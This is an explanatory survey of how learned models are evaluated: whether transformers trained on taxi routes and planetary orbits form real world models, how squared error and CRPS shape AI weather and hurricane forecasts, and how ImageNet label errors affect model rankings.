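The random-walk model may have had a good map after all. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) calculated the model's average activations when the taxi was at each intersection, then compared activations from new rides with these averages. This identified the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also usually determine from the activations which intersection each street led to.

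To test whether the model uses this information, they edited its activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, one turn from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose, in more than half of the trials, the turn that leads from the new position to the destination. They also found a signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

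Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to the model's storage of thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. On long rides, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another can become stronger. The model then tends to choose a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. The comparison with corrupted routes doesn't rule this out, because a model that confuses similar intersections wouldn't make the same errors as a program that relabels turns at random. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

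They also question what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the activations correctly showed that both routes ended at the same intersection, yet the model failed the test on 94 of them. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the activations still almost always showed the right intersection. A low score can therefore come from long, unusual continuations.

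Some of the original result also came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a model on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. It scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes were valid when random detours replaced 75% of the turns. Training the model to predict its own next internal state as well raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. A model trained to predict several tokens ahead scored only 0.32 on compression, about half the first model's score, but handled detours about as well, with 87% of its routes valid.

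None of this changes the conclusion about the shortest-path models. With the same kind of readout, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in one model and 17.1% in the other. The 91% and 92% in the first table are averages over the positions on test routes, so they can be high even if accuracy is below 90% for most intersections. These models did have a signal for the direction of the destination, which may explain how they found such good routes without an accurate map.

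The model may lack a map, or it may have one but track the taxi's position incorrectly. The difference matters little to a passenger, but it matters to a developer because better tracking would improve only a model that already has the map.

### Planetary orbits without the law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which allowed very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

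$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, this law also applies to problems other than predicting orbits.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had captured Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Planets move little from one observation to the next, so even a crude method can score well, but the model's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays put.

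The researchers then used what they call an **inductive bias probe**. A small set of examples never settles the answer for new cases, so any learning system must rely on a built-in tendency, its inductive bias. A model that has learned Newton's mechanics should generalise from a few examples as though the answer depended on the bodies' masses, positions and velocities. The probe trains the model further (fine-tunes it) on a small artificial dataset in which the answer depends only on the true state, records its predictions for new inputs, and repeats this with many such datasets.

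When there are finitely many states and the answers are yes or no, the probe gives two scores. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \text{same state}\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \text{different states}\big)$$

R-IB is high if the model gives the same answer to inputs in the same state, and D-IB is high if it gives different answers to inputs in different states. A model that always answers yes gets a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0.

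For orbits, where the state can vary continuously, the researchers compared the model's predictions with those of a simple method given the true state. After fine-tuning on 100 datasets, the model often gave similar predictions for very different orbital states and different predictions for very similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of solar systems, then had a program search for a formula that fitted the predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. They ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar examples, and the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

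The five formulas are good evidence that the model's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but not that the model contains five laws of its own, because a search like this returns some formula for almost any set of numbers.

The researchers' experiments with Othello suggest an explanation. When they fine-tuned a model to predict the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal next moves unchanged. Next-token prediction requires only the legal moves, and many different boards have the same legal moves.

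The Othello results also raise a doubt about the probe. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB, while the same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. After both were fine-tuned to predict which player had more pieces, the trained network was 96% accurate and the untrained one 75%. Training on games had clearly given the network useful information about the board that the probe's scores did not reflect.

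### Two replies to the orbit study

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure came from three design choices. The first was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and start training with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin, so the model had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. In the published model, a simple readout recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. The force depends on distances, which the model could hardly calculate from such inaccurate positions.

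Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This had worked worse than bins in the original study, probably because small errors grow when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the models much better at correcting such errors. Numerical coordinates then worked better than bins at every dataset size tested.

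Even with both changes, the force did not appear clearly until the model was also limited to fewer past positions. Predicting the next position with Newton's law requires only the two latest positions, which give the planet's location and velocity. With just those two, a simple readout recovered the force from the model's activations with an R² of 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but the readout recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly.

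In their reply, Liu and colleagues concede that accurate prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned Newton's law, and they call prediction necessary but not sufficient for a world model. They dispute the claims that transformers can't learn the law from orbits and that a model without it must be relying on a jumble of rules of thumb. An ellipse is a coherent description of an orbit, even though it doesn't explain the motion.

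The evidence for a Newtonian model is weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. If $\vec r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is a short time between steps, the acceleration is approximately

$$\vec a_i \approx \frac{\vec r_{i+1} - 2\vec r_i + \vec r_{i-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

and the force is proportional to it. A network that receives $\vec r_{i-1}$ and $\vec r_i$ and accurately predicts $\vec r_{i+1}$ has almost everything needed to work out the force by subtraction, so it would be surprising if a readout couldn't find it. All the simulated planets also orbited a star of the same mass, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model had captured how force depends on mass. Finally, a readout shows that the information is present, whereas the original study tested whether the model could apply the law to a new task.

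Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to testing a model by fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning changes the model and could erase the knowledge the test is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a simple readout from the unchanged model. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the readout's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model's estimates. Fine-tuning had weakened the signals for speed and distance. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

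That criticism fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It may not apply to the larger test behind the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew star masses from a range for that test.

The two replies also disagree on how well the force can be read out when the model has a long record of past positions. Internò and colleagues count a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, as recovering the law, while Liu and colleagues treat an R² of about 0.9 as only partial success.

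Testing a model by fine-tuning it can also overstate what the model had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested models on a simulation of exploding stars, which the models had predicted poorly. The readout's correlation with the true energy was only about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.71, so the model had evidently learned the task during the test.

### When predictions are all that is wanted

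Someone who only wants directions in a city where streets never close loses little by using the shortest-path model. The transformer that fits ellipses is the better choice for predicting where a planet will be. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, models that could use more past positions predicted more accurately, because an estimate from many points is less sensitive to noise than one from two.

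A model can fail when it encounters something that the test set didn't include. A single detour usually made the shortest-path model fail. A similar test in molecular docking altered the binding site, and co-folding models often left the ligand where it had been. If an evaluator knows which changes are likely, the simplest approach is to include them in the test. A buyer of navigation software would learn more from the detour results than from a compression score, since a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

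The missing structure also matters to scientists who want to use a model to answer new questions. Teoh and colleagues mention Ptolemy, whose Earth-centred system accurately predicted positions in the sky but implied that the Moon was twice as far from Earth at some times as at others. The Moon would then look twice as wide at its closest as at its farthest, a difference that would be visible to the naked eye but does not occur. Scoring the system only on positions would not have revealed this error.

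The design choices that produced Newtonian forces are not yet much help in discovering an unknown law, because people would limit a model to two past positions only if they already suspected that two were enough. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about a system that models the orbit of Mars with an ellipse and Kepler's area law. The system's success depends on built-in assumptions that arguably contain some of Kepler's insight.

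### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models that researchers trained from scratch on a single domain. The compression and distinction tests also require a complete set of rules, which exists for a street map or a board game but not for medicine or ordinary conversation.

Vafa and colleagues ran a version of their tests on the large language models of 2024, using puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged an additional clue to be allowed after one set but not the other. Its compression score was 0.21. The paper states that no model scored above 0.40, although its results give 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). All of these models are now far behind the leading ones.

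In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the models were not told that the numbers were forces, so they had to guess what they were predicting. They could very likely have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied.

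*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can learn a map from its prompt and use it. The prompt contained a long random walk over a hidden grid whose squares were named with arbitrary words. As the walk went on, the activations for words on neighbouring squares became more alike, so the model was forming a kind of map. The prompt then included as many as ten examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", without stating the rule, and the model had to give the result in a new case.

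On a grid of 16 squares, the open models tested were right only about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the main difficulty was using the map rather than working out the rule. The leading closed reasoning models did better but were still unreliable.

The way the prompt presents the task may explain part of this. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) found that a few demonstrations enabled even a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to use such a map. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), models with fewer than a billion parameters can keep track of people and things in natural stories better than human readers can. Text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters had failed completely on an earlier test that asked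 what was in which box.

Developers now also use language models to simulate environments in which AI agents can practise. The simulator predicts the result of each action, then bases its next prediction on that result. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that accuracy on single steps does not guarantee reliability over many. If a simulator is right 99% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

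## Weather forecasting: why the lowest error can be an unrealistic forecast

A conventional weather model uses physical laws to calculate how the atmosphere will change. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, and feeds each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. By 2023 several AI models had lower average errors than the best physical model, even though their maps lacked fine detail and their storms were often much too weak. These flaws were partly due to the metric, which gives the best score to a forecast that averages over everything that might happen.

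### Squared error and the average forecast

Evaluators compare a forecast with the actual weather at every point of a grid covering the Earth. The **mean squared error** (MSE) is the average of the squared differences, and many papers report its square root, the RMSE.

Suppose that 10 mm of rain will fall tomorrow at either A or B, with equal chances, and that the other place will stay dry. These are the expected squared errors of three forecasts, added over the two places:

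- "10 mm at A" is exactly right half the time. Otherwise it is off by 10 mm at both places, which gives 10² + 10² = 200, so the expected error is 100.
- "5 mm at both" is always off by 5 mm at both places, which gives 5² + 5² = 50.
- "No rain" is always off by 10 mm at one place, which gives 100.

If 10 mm of rain is equally likely to fall at A or at B, but never at both, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 5 mm at each place, which never happens. A forecast of 10 mm at A has an even chance of being perfect, but it scores no better on average than a forecast of no rain. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because misplaced rain counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it fell.

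The same thing happens with any uncertain quantity. If the outcome $y$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-y)^2] = (x-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The forecaster can't change $\sigma^2$, so the best choice is $x = \mu$. A model trained on squared error therefore learns to predict averages. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) explains that small features are the least predictable at long range, so the model learns to suppress them.

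A forecast of 5 mm at both places is correct as an average and gets the total right, but it is wrong as a description of tomorrow's weather. An engineer who closes a road whenever the forecast exceeds 8 mm would never close it.

### How researchers found the blurring

Developers knew about the problem early. *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (2020) warned that its model's maps weren't necessarily realistic and that no extreme events remained in its five-day forecasts.

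Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, examined Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model that had beaten the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on standard error measures. He calculated power spectra, which show how much energy a weather map has in waves of each length. The spectra of the physical forecasts hardly changed as the forecasts extended further ahead. Pangu-Weather's forecasts lost energy at wavelengths as long as 500 to 700 km, although its grid points were only about 28 km apart.

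He also tested whether the winds fitted the pressure pattern. Away from the equator and the ground, the wind is roughly in geostrophic balance, where the force from pressure differences offsets the effect of the Earth's rotation:

$$\vec V_g = \frac{1}{f}\,\hat k \times \nabla\Phi$$

Here $\Phi$ describes the height of a surface of constant pressure, $\nabla\Phi$ is its slope, $\hat k$ points upwards and $f$ depends on latitude. Real winds depart from this balance. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, both the balanced wind and the departures were too weak, and the departures made up too small a share of the total wind. Like the validity checks on docked molecules, this test checks whether the parts of a prediction fit together. Bonavita's sample for this test covered only three days.

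His example of the practical effect was Typhoon Doksuri, which hit East Asia in July 2023. The lower the pressure at a storm's centre, the stronger the storm. Doksuri's central pressure was 944 hectopascals. Five and a half days ahead, the physical model forecast 957 hectopascals, while Pangu-Weather forecast a much weaker storm, at 986.

Averaging may not explain all of this blurring. ECMWF also runs its physical model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and Bonavita compared Pangu-Weather with the average of those runs. For forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead, the average kept nearly all its fine detail, whereas Pangu-Weather had lost much of it. The runs tend to be too alike, so their average may be a little too sharp, but Pangu-Weather was apparently blurrier than the uncertainty justified.

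Squared error can also miss the opposite fault, too much small-scale noise. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) describes a model whose RMSE stayed good even though such noise had pushed its winds out of geostrophic balance. Smoothing the output made it more physically consistent.

### Scoring a range of possible weather

An **ensemble** is a set of forecasts, called members, each describing one way the weather could develop. Physical forecasting centres have used ensembles for about three decades. The usual metric for them is the **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS):

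$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Here $y$ is the actual outcome, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent random draws from the ensemble. The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome. The second lowers the score more when the members are more spread out, and lower scores are better.

In the rain example, suppose half the members have 10 mm at A and none at B, and the other half have the reverse. At each place, the members' average distance from the outcome is 5 mm, whether 0 or 10 mm falls. Two random draws from the members differ by 10 mm half the time, so their average difference is also 5 mm. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 mm.

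*FourCastNet 3* (2025) notes that the CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error. The forecast of 5 mm is always off by 5, so it scores 5, and "10 mm at A" also averages 5 at each place. The blurred forecast therefore no longer beats the one that names a place, and the ensemble made of possible weather beats both. Too much spread doesn't help, since an ensemble split between 0 and 20 mm would also score 5.

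AI developers also began to train on this score. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe FGN, a Google DeepMind model. In training, FGN makes two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from the same starting weather but with different random inputs. At each place the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1-y| + |x_2-y|\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|$$

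If both forecasts are the same, the penalty is the absolute error. The model can lower its average penalty by making the forecasts differ where the weather is uncertain.

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained a model at ECMWF on a similar penalty, and the model beat the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast, an earlier DeepMind ensemble model, on 99.9% of the quantities compared, and its forecasts generally kept their fine detail out to 15 days. But training on CRPS doesn't guarantee the right amount of detail. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), most models trained on squared error lose 5% to 15% of the atmosphere's kinetic energy over 15 days, while FourCastNet 3, which was trained on CRPS, gains energy.

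### Record-breaking heat

A forecast that averages possible outcomes is rarely extreme, so it tends to have trouble predicting record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI models forecast too few temperature and wind records and underestimated the size of those records. They found that physical models did better, especially on heat.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that such studies mostly compare two different kinds of forecast. The AI models estimate the average, while the physical benchmark is usually a single run, which can overshoot or miss. Testing only on days when a record was broken also favours forecasts that tend to be high. In the rain example, a forecaster who always announced 10 mm at both places would have no error in a test limited to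 places where it rained.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, using temperatures over land in 2022. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. They scored the forecast probability of a record with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if a record fell, 0 if not). These are the results three days ahead, except for the last column, which gives the range over lead times from 12 hours to five days:

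| Ensemble | CRPS, improvement on physical ensemble | Brier score for records, improvement | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |
| The same with a statistical correction | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (GenCast) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (FGN) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction used earlier forecasts to adjust the physical ensemble's average and spread. This eliminated most of the complete misses, but the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, so its probabilities were less accurate than those of the AI models.

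The result depends on the reference, an "analysis" that combines observations with a physical model to estimate the weather on a grid. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the analysis from which ECMWF starts its forecasts, which is newer than the ERA5 analysis. ERA5 has 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 and the newer analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. When the researchers used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physical ensemble gave better probabilities for records three days ahead. By contrast, an AI model trained only on ERA5 beat the physical ensemble for 2020 when scored against ERA5, but did worst when scored against the newer analysis.

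The AI models also did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent test. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physical ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. But about half the station records were still higher than every member of either AI ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for the physical ensemble. This is good evidence that the AI ensembles were better at forecasting heat records in 2022, but one year of data on one variable isn't enough to tell whether they are better at forecasting storms or heavy rain.

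### Hurricanes

The difference between a low error and a realistic forecast is especially clear for hurricanes. Large-scale winds steer a storm, and AI models predict those winds well. A storm's strength depends on a compact core that a coarse grid can't represent properly. *Comparison of AI and NWP models in operational severe weather forecasting* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted better tracks but storms that were too weak. Yang, Chen and Nie (2026) found that physical models still predicted strength better than AI models, although the AI models' underestimates had shrunk since 2024.

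Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, a version of FGN, is much better at forecasting a cyclone's strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature in August, describes the model. It trains on gridded weather data and expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms, and it has separate outputs for a storm's position, strength and size. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

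The track errors behind this claim are for the average position of the ensemble's members. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that an average has a built-in advantage over a single run. If half the members predicted that a storm would pass to the left of an island and half predicted that it would pass to the right, the average track would cross the island, which no member predicted. But when they tested the model against ECMWF's ensemble, Alet and colleagues compared averages with averages, and they also scored the full range of forecasts.

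*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025. That year the model helped the center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The model's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. Its predictions of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines several models predicted strength better. The center's forecasters already had the model's output to help them when they made the official forecasts.

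### How much the new metric explains

The clearest evidence about the metric comes from rescoring old forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted each model's single forecasts into the best probability forecasts derivable from them, then scored those with extra weight on extremes. GraphCast, a DeepMind model from the squared-error period, beat ECMWF's main physical forecast for every variable, type of record and lead time considered. The blurred maps evidently contained more information about extremes than the values shown on them suggested. However, users get that benefit only if someone converts the forecasts first.

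Changing the training target can also make the forecast maps more realistic. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) fine-tuned a single-forecast model with a modified penalty, which removed the usual smoothing. At longer range, the model's forecasts had slightly too much energy at small scales, the opposite of smoothing.

ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compared versions of its AI model. Training on errors several steps ahead improved track forecasts but made the forecast storms far too weak. Fine-tuning without those extra steps kept most of the improvement in tracks and, without a larger model, made strength forecasts about as good as the physical model's, and better beyond 36 hours.

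However, a probabilistic score is not enough to get hurricane strength right. Lowry warns that ECMWF's AI ensembles still forecast storms that are too weak. Alet and colleagues point out that the gridded analyses are too coarse to contain a storm's true maximum wind, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would still underestimate the storm. In their tests, most of the gain in strength came from the separate storm outputs, which are trained on the expert records, a better reference.

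Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, got a similar improvement without changing ECMWF's AI model, by training a second program to correct its storm forecasts. On storms from 2025, the original model's winds were too weak by almost 29 knots on average, and the corrected winds by about 2 knots. The average size of the error fell to about 11 knots, roughly the same as for DeepMind's model.

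Much of the AI models' apparent weakness on heat records came from comparing averages with single runs. Better models also helped, since the AI ensembles beat even the corrected physical ensemble. For hurricane strength, the storm records and corrections seem to have mattered more than the score.

### Whether the pieces fit together

CRPS can also fail to penalize an unrealistic forecast, because evaluators normally calculate it for one place at a time. Suppose half the members of an ensemble are dry everywhere and half have 10 mm at both A and B, although neither outcome can happen. At each place, half the members have 0 mm and half have 10 mm, so the CRPS is 2.5, the same as for the realistic ensemble.

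Evaluators can catch this by also scoring the total over both places, or the larger of the two amounts:

| Forecast | CRPS at each place | CRPS of the total | CRPS of the larger amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm at A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 mm at both | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Half the members 10 mm at A, half 10 mm at B | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the members dry, half 10 mm at both | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Only the realistic ensemble does best in every column. The total alone would give a perfect score to the blurred forecast.

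Alet and colleagues (2025) ran checks of this kind on areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on area averages and 7.5% on area maximums, although its training penalised errors only at individual places. They suggest that this training also works for whole areas because all the variation in a forecast comes from 32 random numbers that affect the whole map, so the model can't easily change the forecast for one town without changing it for the next.

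The forecasts still had some faults that did not show up in the overall scores. Some humidity maps contained faint honeycomb patterns that matched the model's internal mesh. One training run also produced a model whose forecasts sometimes became unstable, which the researchers discovered from its power spectra.

A referee raised the same concern in the published peer reviews of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) and argued that an ensemble could be reliable at every point and still distort physical balances. The researchers added area scores, power spectra and scores for quantities calculated from several variables. They also showed that a conventional storm-tracking program could follow the storms in the model's gridded weather, which requires the pressure and temperature patterns to fit together. Their reply doesn't include a direct test of geostrophic balance.

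Another referee criticised the rule of scoring a storm only when every model in the comparison had predicted it. A model that rarely predicted storms could miss many and still score well on the few it did predict. The researchers' separate scores for track and wind probabilities don't use this rule.

None of these scores measures how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. Lowry writes that DeepMind's model had by far the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, but that its early forecasts changed much more between runs than the official forecast did. The National Hurricane Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to avoid such changes, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that shifts every six hours.

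## ImageNet: wrong labels and the ranking of models

A metric can give every model the wrong score and still rank the models correctly. The best evidence about when this happens comes from ImageNet, a test of image recognition with thousands of wrong labels. Researchers have relabelled its pictures, collected new ones by the same procedure, and retrained old model designs on quite different data, and each time they could check whether the ranking changed.

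### One label for each picture

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A model trains on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, and evaluators then test it on 50,000 others. The usual metric is top-1 accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the model's first choice matches the stored label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the model's first five choices.

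Each ImageNet picture has only one label, even if it shows objects from several categories. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse, which are all ImageNet categories. If the label is "keyboard", a model that answers "mouse" is marked wrong even though the picture shows a mouse. Some categories also overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and skill at recognising objects doesn't help a model guess which of the two is the label. Top-5 accuracy counts a model as correct if any of its first five guesses matches the label. This avoids many of these false errors, but it also gives credit to a model whose first four guesses aren't in the picture at all.

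ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of each category and paid workers to discard those that didn't fit. The workers checked a proposed label rather than choosing one from the full list. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) found that this method was poor at catching errors, and that the label of an ambiguous picture depended mostly on which search had returned it.

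### Relabelling the test pictures

In *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues had people relabel the test pictures, allowing several labels for each. A model's first choice counted as correct if it matched any of them. Recent models had improved much less on the new labels than on the old ones. The leading models also predicted the new labels better than the original labels did. Some of the recent progress had apparently come from learning patterns specific to the original labelling.

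Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, looked for plainly wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. A program picked out suspicious labels, and paid workers checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet at least 6% were. The true rates may be higher, since nobody checked the labels that the program hadn't flagged.

Northcutt and colleagues then tested how many errors it would take to change a ranking. They compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, on corrected labels, and varied the share of pictures that had originally been mislabelled. ResNet-18 scored higher than ResNet-50 once that share rose by about six percentage points. A likely reason is that the larger network had learned more of the mistakes in its training labels, which lowered its score on the corrected labels.

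They present this as a warning, which is reasonable for anyone whose data has more errors than ImageNet. For ImageNet itself, the result is fairly reassuring, because the larger network was still better at its actual error rate.

### A new test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedure to build a new test set. They took pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and gave paid workers the same instructions. Then they ran dozens of existing models on 10,000 of the new pictures. These are some of the results:

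| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

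Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. The ranking of the models hardly changed. PNASNet and NASNet swapped places, but their scores were within half a point of each other on both test sets, and each new score has a margin of error of about one point.

Later models' scores fell slightly less on the new pictures than earlier models' scores did. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. This is evidence against the suspicion that developers had fitted their models to the original test pictures through years of tuning, because the later models had gone through more tuning and should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues also got almost exactly the original scores when they used only the easiest pictures they had collected. So the new pictures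 were probably just a little harder, and the models were sensitive to that.

But the new set was labelled in the same way as the old one, with one label per picture and the same method of checking. A model that had learned the habits of the original labellers would still have an advantage on the new set. The stable order is therefore good evidence against overfitting to particular pictures, but much weaker evidence that the labels don't affect the ranking.

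*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) partly fills this gap by allowing several labels per picture in both sets. Every model tested still lost 5% to 8% on the new pictures, so single labels seem to explain only part of the drop. Two of the people who labelled the same pictures lost less than one point.

### The case for a flawed benchmark

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, argues from results like these that benchmarks only have to rank models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay announcing his book on the subject, he accepts the usual complaints that models exploit quirks in the data, developers chase scores, and test results give a distorted picture of ability, especially in comparisons with people. Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but researchers put them on the internet. He calls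 benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though they shouldn't have.

His explanation is that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but rankings do. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Popular models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and their ImageNet ranking carries over to many other datasets.

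*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) is the most demanding test of this idea. Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could manage, full of noisy material from the web. The main network designs of the ImageNet years ranked in the same order on both datasets, whether trained from scratch or fine-tuned. Each design's improvement over earlier ones was also strongly correlated between the two datasets.

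This result goes further than the one from the new test set because it rules out dependence on ImageNet's own labels. However, it applies to model designs rather than finished models. Each design was trained on the dataset used to test it, so no design had an advantage in its training data.

There is also a mathematical reason to tolerate wrong labels if they are wrong at random, because they then affect scores in the same way as the imperfect judge in the first section. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, whatever the models answer. A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 82%, and one that is right 88% of the time scores 80.4%, so a lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.6. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the lead can't reverse, except by chance in a small sample.

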